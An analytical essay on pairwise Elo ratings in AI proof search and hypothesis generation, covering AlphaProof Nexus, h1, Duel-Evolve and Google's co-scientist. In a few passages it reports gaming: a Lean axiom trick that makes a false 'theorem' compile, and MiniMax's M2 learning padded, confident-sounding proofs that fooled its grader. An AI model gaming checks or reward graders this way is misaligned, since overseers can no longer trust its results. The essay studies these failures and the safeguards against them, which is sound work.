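### The problems favour the full agent

The comparison included only problems that the full agent had solved. The researchers never ran the basic agent on all 353 problems, so the comparison left out any that the basic agent could have solved but the full agent couldn't.

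Running the full agent again on the nine problems removes part of this bias, because a lucky first success doesn't help it in the new attempts. On the six problems in the table, it failed in more than a quarter of the new attempts. But the set still contains too many problems of the kind the full agent is good at.

Suppose half of all solvable problems suit the full agent, which solves them 80 percent of the time, while the basic agent solves them 20 percent of the time. The rates are reversed for the other half, so the two agents are equally good overall. Of the problems the full agent solves in its first run, 80 percent will suit it. If both agents then retry all the problems it solved, the full agent will succeed 68 percent of the time and the basic agent 32 percent.

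This selection bias makes the basic agent's results more impressive, because it solved every problem in a set chosen from those the full agent had solved, and most of them at lower cost. The bias also weakens the case for the full agent on problems 125 and 138, because this selection would produce such exceptions even if neither agent were better overall.

### What else comes with the ratings

Unlike the basic agent, the full agent has AlphaProof, the cache of settled gaps, shared sketches, raters, and ratings in the prompt. The rest of its prompt is different too, so an advantage on problem 125 could come from any of these differences or from a combination.

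AlphaProof probably accounts for some of the full agent's advantage. Agent B, which adds only AlphaProof to the basic agent, was more efficient than the basic agent on problem 125 and one other problem. The full agent did better still, so AlphaProof alone doesn't explain all of it. Sharing may make AlphaProof more useful, since a lemma it proves for one prover becomes available to all ten.

Agent C has shared sketches and raters but no AlphaProof, so comparing it with the basic agent comes closest to testing the ratings. Tsoukalas and colleagues plotted one point for agent C on each problem, based on ten attempts, but they mainly discuss the other three agents. They describe the basic agent or agent B as the best choice for most problems, and single out the full agent on problem 125. Agent C was therefore not the best choice on most of the six problems. Even if it had clearly won, the ratings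 might not be the reason, because any other way of passing sketches between provers might have worked as well.

A less prominent experiment is more informative about the ratings. The researchers ran the full agent with a single prover. It had no other provers to share with, but it still chose its starting sketch from the database instead of continuing from its latest one. This version did worse than the basic agent, and the researchers concluded that sampling from the database is useful only for coordinating several provers.

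The selection rule may partly explain this. Late in a search, its bonus for unvisited sketches would usually make a lone prover continue from its latest sketch, as the basic agent does, but with the added cost of the raters. Earlier, the ratings have more influence and can send the prover back to an older sketch, but the experiment provides no evidence that going back helped.

The full agent was more efficient with three or six provers than with ten on the easier problems, but no better on the hardest ones. The researchers kept ten as the default because the results varied so much from run to run.

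The raters' fees alone probably don't explain why the full agent cost more on most problems. Gemini 3.0 Flash costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, a quarter of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the seven sketches in a match total 35,000 tokens and the rater writes 5,000 tokens, the match costs about 3 cents. A thousand matches would cost about $33, about a tenth of the full agent's average of $317. Unless a search uses many thousands of matches, most of the extra money must go to the provers. That would mean the ratings and the sharing didn't save the provers enough work on these problems.

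The choice of prover model mattered far more than any of this. When Gemini 3.0 Flash was the prover, the system solved none of the nine problems, even with 100 provers per problem, 24 hours and access to AlphaProof.

### A better loop on the same model

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent for the main run because simple loops did poorly on competition problems at the time. They expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues at Meta showed that a better simple loop could reduce that advantage without a better model.

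The h1 system gives one prover a Lean file to edit and reports errors and open goals after every edit. The prover can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate checker compares the result with the original theorem. If the checker rejects it, a language model summarizes the verified progress, failed approaches and useful lemmas, and the prover continues from the same file. The system doesn't use raters, shared sketches or AlphaProof.

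Moalla and colleagues made sixteen attempts at each of the six problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind the provers in AlphaProof Nexus. These are the results for the five problems other than 125:

| System | Success rate | Mean cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic agent, teams of three | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full agent | 76% | $317 |

Two accounting differences make h1's lead larger than it looks. Its costs include the higher price for long prompts, while the AlphaProof Nexus costs don't, and the full agent's $317 leaves out the cost of running AlphaProof. When Moalla and colleagues also counted h1's failed attempts, its average rose only to $138. They couldn't do the same for AlphaProof Nexus because the costs of its failed attempts aren't public.

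All sixteen of h1's attempts at problem 125 ended because Lean repeatedly timed out and h1 couldn't recover. If these attempts count as failures, h1's average over all six problems is 68.75 percent, slightly below the full agent's 71.67 percent. The timeouts are a weakness in how h1 connects to Lean, so they are poor evidence about whether a simple loop could find the proof. The basic agent did find it, though rarely. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with more elaborate systems using the same model on 707 benchmark problems. Problem 125 was one of only two that the more elaborate system solved and h1 didn't.

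h1 also shows how easily a weak baseline can make an elaborate search look good. On the six problems, one h1 attempt with detailed prompts succeeded more often than six attempts with one-line prompts, at the same limit of $150 per attempt. Among other things, the detailed prompts told the prover not to give up just because a problem was open. A change of wording therefore had a larger effect than five extra attempts, which is a reason for caution about any comparison between the basic and full agents, whose prompts also differ. Moalla and colleagues ran this prompt comparison on the same six problems they used for the cost comparison, so their own result may be slightly flattering.

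Simple loops have since become cheap on competition problems. In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to prove 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition. The average cost, including failures, was $0.17 per problem. The first attempt solved 85.7 percent. For the rest, the system started a new conversation from the saved file and notes, much as AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent does between episodes.

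Open conjectures are much harder, and Ganguly and colleagues didn't try the Erdős problems. But the cost of rating matters more when the prover is cheap. In AlphaProof Nexus, rating is cheap because the raters' model costs a quarter as much per token as the provers' model. If the prover is already one of the cheapest models available, a match that involves reading seven long files may cost as much as a lot of extra proving.

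### Elo scores in a short search

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, describes a more direct trial of Elo scores in Lean. The task was to write programs and prove that they meet their specifications. A parent agent sent out up to four subagents with different advice, read their reports, and could adopt one of their partial proofs as the new starting point. The whole search could make at most 50 calls to a language model.

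Yao had a language model rank the subagents' submissions, converted the rankings to Elo scores, and showed the parent agent the best submissions so far. In small trials, this didn't change the solve rate by more than the usual variation between runs.

This is weak evidence against ratings. Yao doesn't give the size of the trials, and small ones could easily miss a useful improvement. With 50 tasks and a solve rate of about two thirds, two independent runs can differ by up to 18 percentage points by chance alone. There was also little to rank, because each subagent used four or five calls and made about one submission. A search therefore produced roughly ten submissions, while AlphaProof Nexus may have thousands of sketches. The Elo scores also only informed the parent agent, which made its own decisions, whereas AlphaProof Nexus uses them directly to choose a parent sketch.

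Other results in the thesis suggest that switching between partial proofs wastes effort and that ratings don't prevent this. With GPT-5.4, the search over partial proofs solved 67.8 percent of 423 tasks within 50 calls, while a single agent working without interruption solved 95 percent. New subagents received advice and a partial proof but not the history behind it, so they spent much of their budget repeating library searches. When Yao redesigned the search so that subagents could inherit an earlier agent's whole conversation, the solve rate rose to 88.2 percent.

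A prover in AlphaProof Nexus may have a similar difficulty when it takes over another prover's sketch, because its prompt doesn't include that prover's full reasoning. The basic agent, by contrast, always continues from its own file and notes.

### Where comparisons have worked

The best results for search guided by a model's own comparisons come from tasks with complete answers. In February 2026, Karlekar and colleagues reported that Duel-Evolve reached 94 percent on 150 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MathBench, about 20 points above the best baseline. On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it reached 37.4 percent, more than 12 points above two other methods that improve answers step by step. The models were small, with 4 billion parameters for the mathematics and 27 billion for the programming.

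Duel-Evolve keeps a pool of answers to one question and repeats three steps:

1. It fits a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons so far, which gives each answer an estimated quality and an uncertainty.
2. It uses Thompson sampling to choose pairs of promising answers, and the model that wrote them judges which is better.
3. It chooses several parents, mixing highly rated answers with recent uncertain ones, and shows them to the model with their estimated scores. The model then writes a new batch.

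The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and Duel-Evolve discards the comparison if the verdict changes. It also stops developing an answer if the highest plausible estimate of its quality is below the lowest plausible estimate for the current leader. For MathBench, the model was given six parent answers at a time and produced 12 new answers each round. Accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent in the first ten rounds and reached 94 percent by round 64.

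Duel-Evolve's method is close to that of AlphaProof Nexus, but it also uses the ratings to choose its final answer, returning the one with the highest estimated quality. A MathBench question has four options, so a large pool of answers will almost always contain a correct one, and much of the achievement is in picking it out. A proof search doesn't need ratings for this, because Lean verifies a finished proof immediately.

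In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 programs for each of 192 competition problems, compare them in pairs and revise the better ones over three generations. A program chosen at random from the first 20 was correct 61 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the top-rated of those 20 and 83 percent for the final choice after three generations.

But for 83 percent of the problems, at least one of the first 20 programs was already correct. With a perfect checker, 20 calls to the model would have matched the final result, which took about 285. On the hardest third of the problems, the share with a correct program among the first 20 also equaled the final result, at 50 percent. The revisions may still have been useful, because a checker could have found further successes in the later generations too. Even so, the gain Zhou and colleagues report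 is much larger than it would have been if something like Lean had checked every program.

Karlekar and colleagues included a partial control, a baseline that drew independent answers and chose between them with the same comparisons, without writing new answers from the best ones. It did about as well as the other simple methods on MathBench and was competitive on LiveCodeBench. So on MathBench, most of Duel-Evolve's gain came from writing new answers based on old ones. This control doesn't show whether it mattered which old answers were used. Duel-Evolve also used more computation than the simple baselines.

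### Elo against a measured score

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to isolating the choice of parents. The researchers evolved the prompts that language models use for tasks such as answering questions. In two versions of their method, a model compared each new prompt with its parent and decided whether to keep it. One version then chose the next parent by measured scores on a small set of examples, and the other by Elo ratings from the model's comparisons. The two versions were otherwise nearly identical.

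Across three configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models on four tasks, Elo selection did better in five of the twelve cases and worse in seven. It scored 1.6 points lower on average, but this average is very uncertain because individual differences ranged from 18 points worse to 10 points better.

Elo ratings did nearly as well as measured scores, which is encouraging because proof sketches have no measured scores. But the two versions would also perform about equally if the choice of parent hardly affected the outcome. To rule that out, Liu and colleagues would have needed a third version that chose parents at random.

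Selection may well matter less than people assume. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared evolutionary systems with simple alternatives on the same budget. One alternative wrote independent programs, and another wrote each new program after seeing earlier ones. In every setting, at least one simple alternative matched or beat the evolutionary system. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) notes that researchers usually credit improvements to the evolutionary loop as a whole. It cites an audit of 27 such systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been tested against a random search with an equal budget. The ablations of ProofEvolve by Ye and colleagues also lack this comparison.

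### The missing run with random ratings

No published run of AlphaProof Nexus replaces the raters' judgements with random numbers. Such a run would keep the ten provers, the shared database, AlphaProof, the cache and the prompts, but give each new sketch a fixed rating drawn at random from the usual range. The search would still concentrate on a few sketches, but chance would determine which ones. If this version found proofs as often as the real one, the benefit of the full agent would have to come from sharing sketches or from AlphaProof.

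False ratings could mislead the provers, which see them in their prompts, as well as the controller. The simplest solution is to hide the ratings from the provers in both versions. Another pair of runs, with and without real ratings in the prompt, would then show whether provers benefit from seeing them.

Repeating the experiment on problem 125 alone would cost around $55,000. The researchers would need about 90 attempts with each version, at $300 per attempt, to distinguish reliably between success rates of 50 and 30 percent. The result would apply only to that problem, which the full agent is already known to solve.

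*Formal Conjectures* includes a fairer set of problems, a random sample of 100 that mathematicians have already solved, though not necessarily in Lean. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved 66 of them on a budget of $25 per problem and 73 on $150. Running both versions once on the whole sample, with a limit of $100 per problem, would cost at most $20,000. Most of the 66 would probably be easy for both versions, so the comparison would depend mainly on the other 34, and detecting anything but a large effect might take several runs on those.

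## What happens when no proof checker has the last word?

A bad rating in AlphaProof Nexus can keep ten provers working on a hopeless sketch, but it can't make the system accept a false theorem, because every finished proof must pass Lean and a separate program called SafeVerify. At worst, the search reaches its limit before any prover develops the right sketch. Researchers now use similar tournaments to rank scientific hypotheses, but no such check follows.

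### What SafeVerify adds to Lean

A file can compile without proving anything worthwhile:

```lean
axiom shortcut : False

theorem one_eq_two : (1 : ℕ) = 2 := shortcut.elim
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This one asserts a contradiction, from which anything follows, so Lean accepts the "theorem" that 1 equals 2. The file contains no `sorry`, so the compiler doesn't print the usual warning. A prover could also cheat by replacing the theorem with an easier one.

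SafeVerify guards against both tricks. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, it compares the finished proof with the original theorem and rejects any disallowed axiom, including `sorryAx`. The basic agent runs it after every episode, and if a prover's file fails, the prover goes back to its previous sketch. The full agent uses SafeVerify as its final validator.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

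Neither program can check whether the Lean statement matches what Erdős meant. The word "density" caused this problem twice. The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. If the share never settles to a limit, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density and an upper density, which are roughly the lowest and highest levels to which the share keeps returning. For example, the share of numbers whose first digit is 1 is about 1/9 up to 999 and about 5/9 up to 1,999, and it swings between these levels forever.

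Problem 741(i) starts with a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. Using natural density, the full agent proved the answer is no. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, then pointed out that Erdős probably meant upper density. The researchers corrected the statement, and the agent proved the answer is yes. Lean correctly accepted both proofs because each one proved the statement as it was written at the time.

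The corrected version of problem 125 uses lower density, and the agent proved that the lower density is zero. Whether the upper density is also zero remains open, so the problem is still unsolved for anyone who reads "density" as upper density.

A similar mismatch arose with problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. The agent solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green said he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't immediately settle that version, but a numerical search then suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it works.

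Automatic tests catch only some of these errors. The opening-terms test for the OEIS conjectures can expose a wrong definition of a sequence, but not a wrong translation of the conjecture about it, so people also reviewed the results. This was much less work than checking a whole proof, because they could concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses.

### An Elo tournament for scientific hypotheses

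Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a scientist states a research goal and a group of Gemini 2.0 agents proposes hypotheses, reviews them using web searches, and compares them in pairs. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The agents judge leading hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, and the others through a single quick comparison. The system prioritizes matches involving new or highly rated hypotheses and tends to pair similar hypotheses.

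One agent keeps revising the top-ranked hypotheses. Each revision enters the tournament as a new hypothesis, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. This closely resembles AlphaProof Nexus, but the co-scientist's final output is a ranked list and a written overview for the scientist to read.

Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings over 203 research goals and found that later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, which they treat as a sign of improving quality. But the system revises the hypotheses its raters prefer and adds lessons from the tournament to its agents' prompts, so ratings would rise even if the agents were only learning what the raters like. The researchers themselves caution that the ratings aren't based on any independent truth.

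Some researchers use such ratings to measure success. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) uses a language model to compare hypotheses from its system, *HypoAgents*, with the abstract of a real paper on the same question, and reports the difference in Elo ratings as one of its main performance figures. A high score shows that the model prefers the generated text to the published abstract, but the hypothesis could still be false.

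### Comparing the ratings with known answers

Gottweis and colleagues tested the co-scientist's ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave the system each question as a research goal, grouped its answers by rating in steps of 50 points, and counted the correct answers in each group. Higher-rated answers were more often correct. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4 percent of the questions.

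Since each question has its own tournament, high ratings could have been more common on easy questions. The researchers therefore measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times. They also found that, within each question, higher-ranked answers were more accurate on average.

This is good evidence that the raters identify correct answers to questions that experts have already settled. A rater can often derive such an answer itself, but it can't derive whether an untested drug will kill leukaemia cells.

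A second experiment was closer to real research. Gottweis and colleagues took 200 examples from biology papers that appeared after the model's training data ended, and tested whether the system could rediscover a paper's hypothesis without seeing the paper. The table shows how often the system's reviews scored a correct idea above an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Review | GPQA | Recent biology papers |
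|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.9% | 52.1% |
| With guidance from earlier reviews | 63.4% | 59.7% |

On the biology papers, the standard review did barely better than chance. This test used review scores rather than Elo ratings, and it probably over-represented ideas that had already done well, which are harder to tell apart. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that success on GPQA carries over to new hypotheses.

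The same biology papers showed that a model with only its own knowledge can easily mistake an old idea for a new one. The reviewing agent gave the published ideas an average novelty score of 6.1 out of 10 without web search and 2.4 with it.

### Experts and laboratory tests

Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals, without telling them which system wrote each output. The co-scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36 (1 is best, 4 is worst). Random rankings would give each system an expected average of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals, so the experts showed hardly any preference. Four language models that ranked outputs on 15 goals also put the co-scientist first, which is further evidence about the kind of output that language models rank highly.

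The laboratory results are more impressive, but they don't test the ratings either. Oncologists picked five drugs to test from 30 top-ranked suggestions for reusing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. From a second list, limited to drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, experts picked three, and one worked in several cell lines. Nobody tested low-ranked drugs, so we can't tell whether those would have worked as often. The experts' choices could also account for much of the success.

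In one case, the ranking was tested against a real discovery. Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species but hadn't yet published the result. They gave the co-scientist minimal background, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery. The match is striking, but one success doesn't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

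A successful assay also doesn't establish that a drug will help patients. Binimetinib, one of the drugs that inhibited leukaemia cells, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial with heavily treated patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes that every claim from an AI research system appear with the stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. For a system like the co-scientist, that would mean stating that a drug works under the conditions of the assay and that the evidence doesn't establish it as a clinically validated therapy.

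*CytoCoScientist* (2026) has a more useful design for checking ratings. A language model compares biological hypotheses in pairs, and the system tests the four with the highest Elo ratings in each round against patient data. It records its predictions before each test and reports results that go in the opposite direction. This design can show how often the top-rated hypotheses fail, but not whether those that missed the top four would have failed more often.

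### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Judging an untried research idea is like judging a proof sketch with gaps, because the reader has to guess whether the missing part will work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well human experts make this guess about research ideas.

The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts had scored proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some by human researchers and others by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to researchers who ran the experiments and wrote a short paper on each, spending an average of 103 hours per idea. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results. All scores are out of 10.

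| Criterion | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas were clearly ahead on all four criteria. Afterwards they were behind on all four, although with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. The AI ideas' larger fall in scores was statistically significant on every criterion.

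Si and colleagues found that proposal scores were mostly only weakly correlated with paper scores, so they didn't reliably predict how the AI ideas would rank against each other. They would have if every AI idea had lost the same number of points. For the AI ideas, excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation, so the most exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. Noise must explain some of the weakness in the correlations, because different people reviewed the proposals and the papers, and each project had only four or five reviews.

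The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Those who reviewed it afterwards could see that it hadn't beaten a simple alternative, or that it cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that the earlier reviewers had almost never mentioned. The researchers had replaced expensive human evaluations with automatic ones for six AI ideas, which might have weakened those ideas, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

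The study covers one narrow kind of research and used human judges. It doesn't measure how well language models would have done.

### Asking a model which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas for a research goal did better on a set of benchmarks. In one example, the ideas are two methods for getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, and the model predicts which succeeds more often. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool that searched for related papers.

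This result matters for Elo ratings because the task is a pairwise comparison, like a match in the co-scientist's tournament. The paper argues that models need the right preparation to use what they know, and it presents a system designed for that purpose. It doesn't conclude that prediction is impossible. The two models that failed are also well over a year old.

### Choosing among proofs in ordinary language

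Even in mathematics, no proof checker can make the final check when proofs are written in ordinary language. MiniMax's *MaxProof* is an evolutionary search for such proofs, built on the company's M3 model. It typically starts with 32 proofs of a problem and has a model grade each one four times. In each of up to ten rounds, it picks four varied, high-scoring proofs and makes two new ones from each, one by repairing it and the other by rewriting it from a new direction.

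The search stops early if at least two proofs get a perfect verdict in all four gradings. MaxProof requires two because a single proof might be graded perfect by mistake. A knockout then chooses the final answer, with three votes per comparison. MiniMax reports that the knockout sometimes passed over a better proof in the pool. Even so, M3 scored above the human gold-medal threshold with this method on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA olympiad.

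### When the judge's verdict becomes the reward

A developer can also use a judge's verdicts as rewards to train the model that writes the proofs. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. An error in the rewards can therefore change how the model writes every later proof, whereas a rating error in AlphaProof Nexus affects one search.

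This happened to MiniMax with M2, the predecessor of M3. One grader with a marking scheme supplied the reward. The training scores kept improving, but the share of proofs that this grader rated highly and an independent scorer rated very low rose from 2.9 to 8.0 percent. The average proof grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and between 70 and 80 percent of proofs came to include features such as numbered step headings and a "Verification" section. The model also learned to write phrases such as "it can be shown" at the hard points.

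For M3, MiniMax made it harder for a bad proof to pass. Fixed rules give zero to abnormal answers, such as extremely long ones, and a model rewrites the rest in a uniform style. Three differently configured graders then score each proof, and the lowest score counts. If each grader independently passed 10 percent of bad proofs, only 0.1 percent would pass all three. But if they all missed the same errors, 10 percent would still pass, so MiniMax uses more than one model and does some of the grading without a marking scheme.

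MiniMax uses a grade as the reward. Using comparisons instead would cancel out a judge's general leniency, but it would also defeat MiniMax's filter, which discards a group of answers when their grades are nearly the same because small differences are probably noise. A strict ranking of four answers might give rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and these would be equally spread out whether the answers differ greatly or are equally worthless.

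The same concern applies to people overseeing AI research. If models choose which findings to show them, they see the work that raters found most convincing, including any the raters overrated. Reading those reports more carefully won't uncover good work that the raters rejected. It may not reveal flaws in the top-ranked work either, since the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study missed many weaknesses until they saw results. Overseers therefore need the code and data behind a finding, and a sample of the work that raters ranked low.

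### Correcting raters with later results

Raters could become more reliable, because experiments eventually produce results that developers can use to retrain them or adjust their scores. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of past projects to predict which new ideas will work.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) follows this approach. The researchers used public leaderboard results to pair competing ideas for the same benchmark, then trained models to name the winner. They report that their model predicts winners robustly and gives useful reasons. This is encouraging, but a rater in a research system must also recognise ideas that fail completely, and those rarely appear on leaderboards.

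Training a judge can also improve its test results without improving its understanding. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train proof judges, which got better at matching verdicts on proofs but not at picking out correct solutions to problems with a known final answer. The researchers concluded that current models often reward style or correct-looking procedure over mathematical validity.

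Spot checks would catch this kind of failure if they included enough work at every rating level. The number of pairs needed depends on how accurate the raters are. If the higher-rated idea in a pair turned out better 76 percent of the time, about 27 pairs would usually be enough to show that the raters beat guessing. At 60 percent, it would take about 190 pairs, or 380 projects. That would require about 39,000 hours of work at the 103 hours per project that Si and colleagues recorded. Automated experiments would require much less human work in fields where computers can run them. The checks would also have to continue throughout training, because the model's writing style can drift towards whatever the current raters reward, as M2's did.

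Proof search is a good place to try this, since Lean can reliably check finished proofs with little effort. AlphaProof Nexus could record which sketches led to finished proofs and test whether raters had preferred them at the time. However, the ratings also decide which sketches get developed, so a low-rated sketch may have no descendants simply because no prover worked on it. The test would be fairer if a small share of episodes went to sketches chosen at random, including those outside the top 64.
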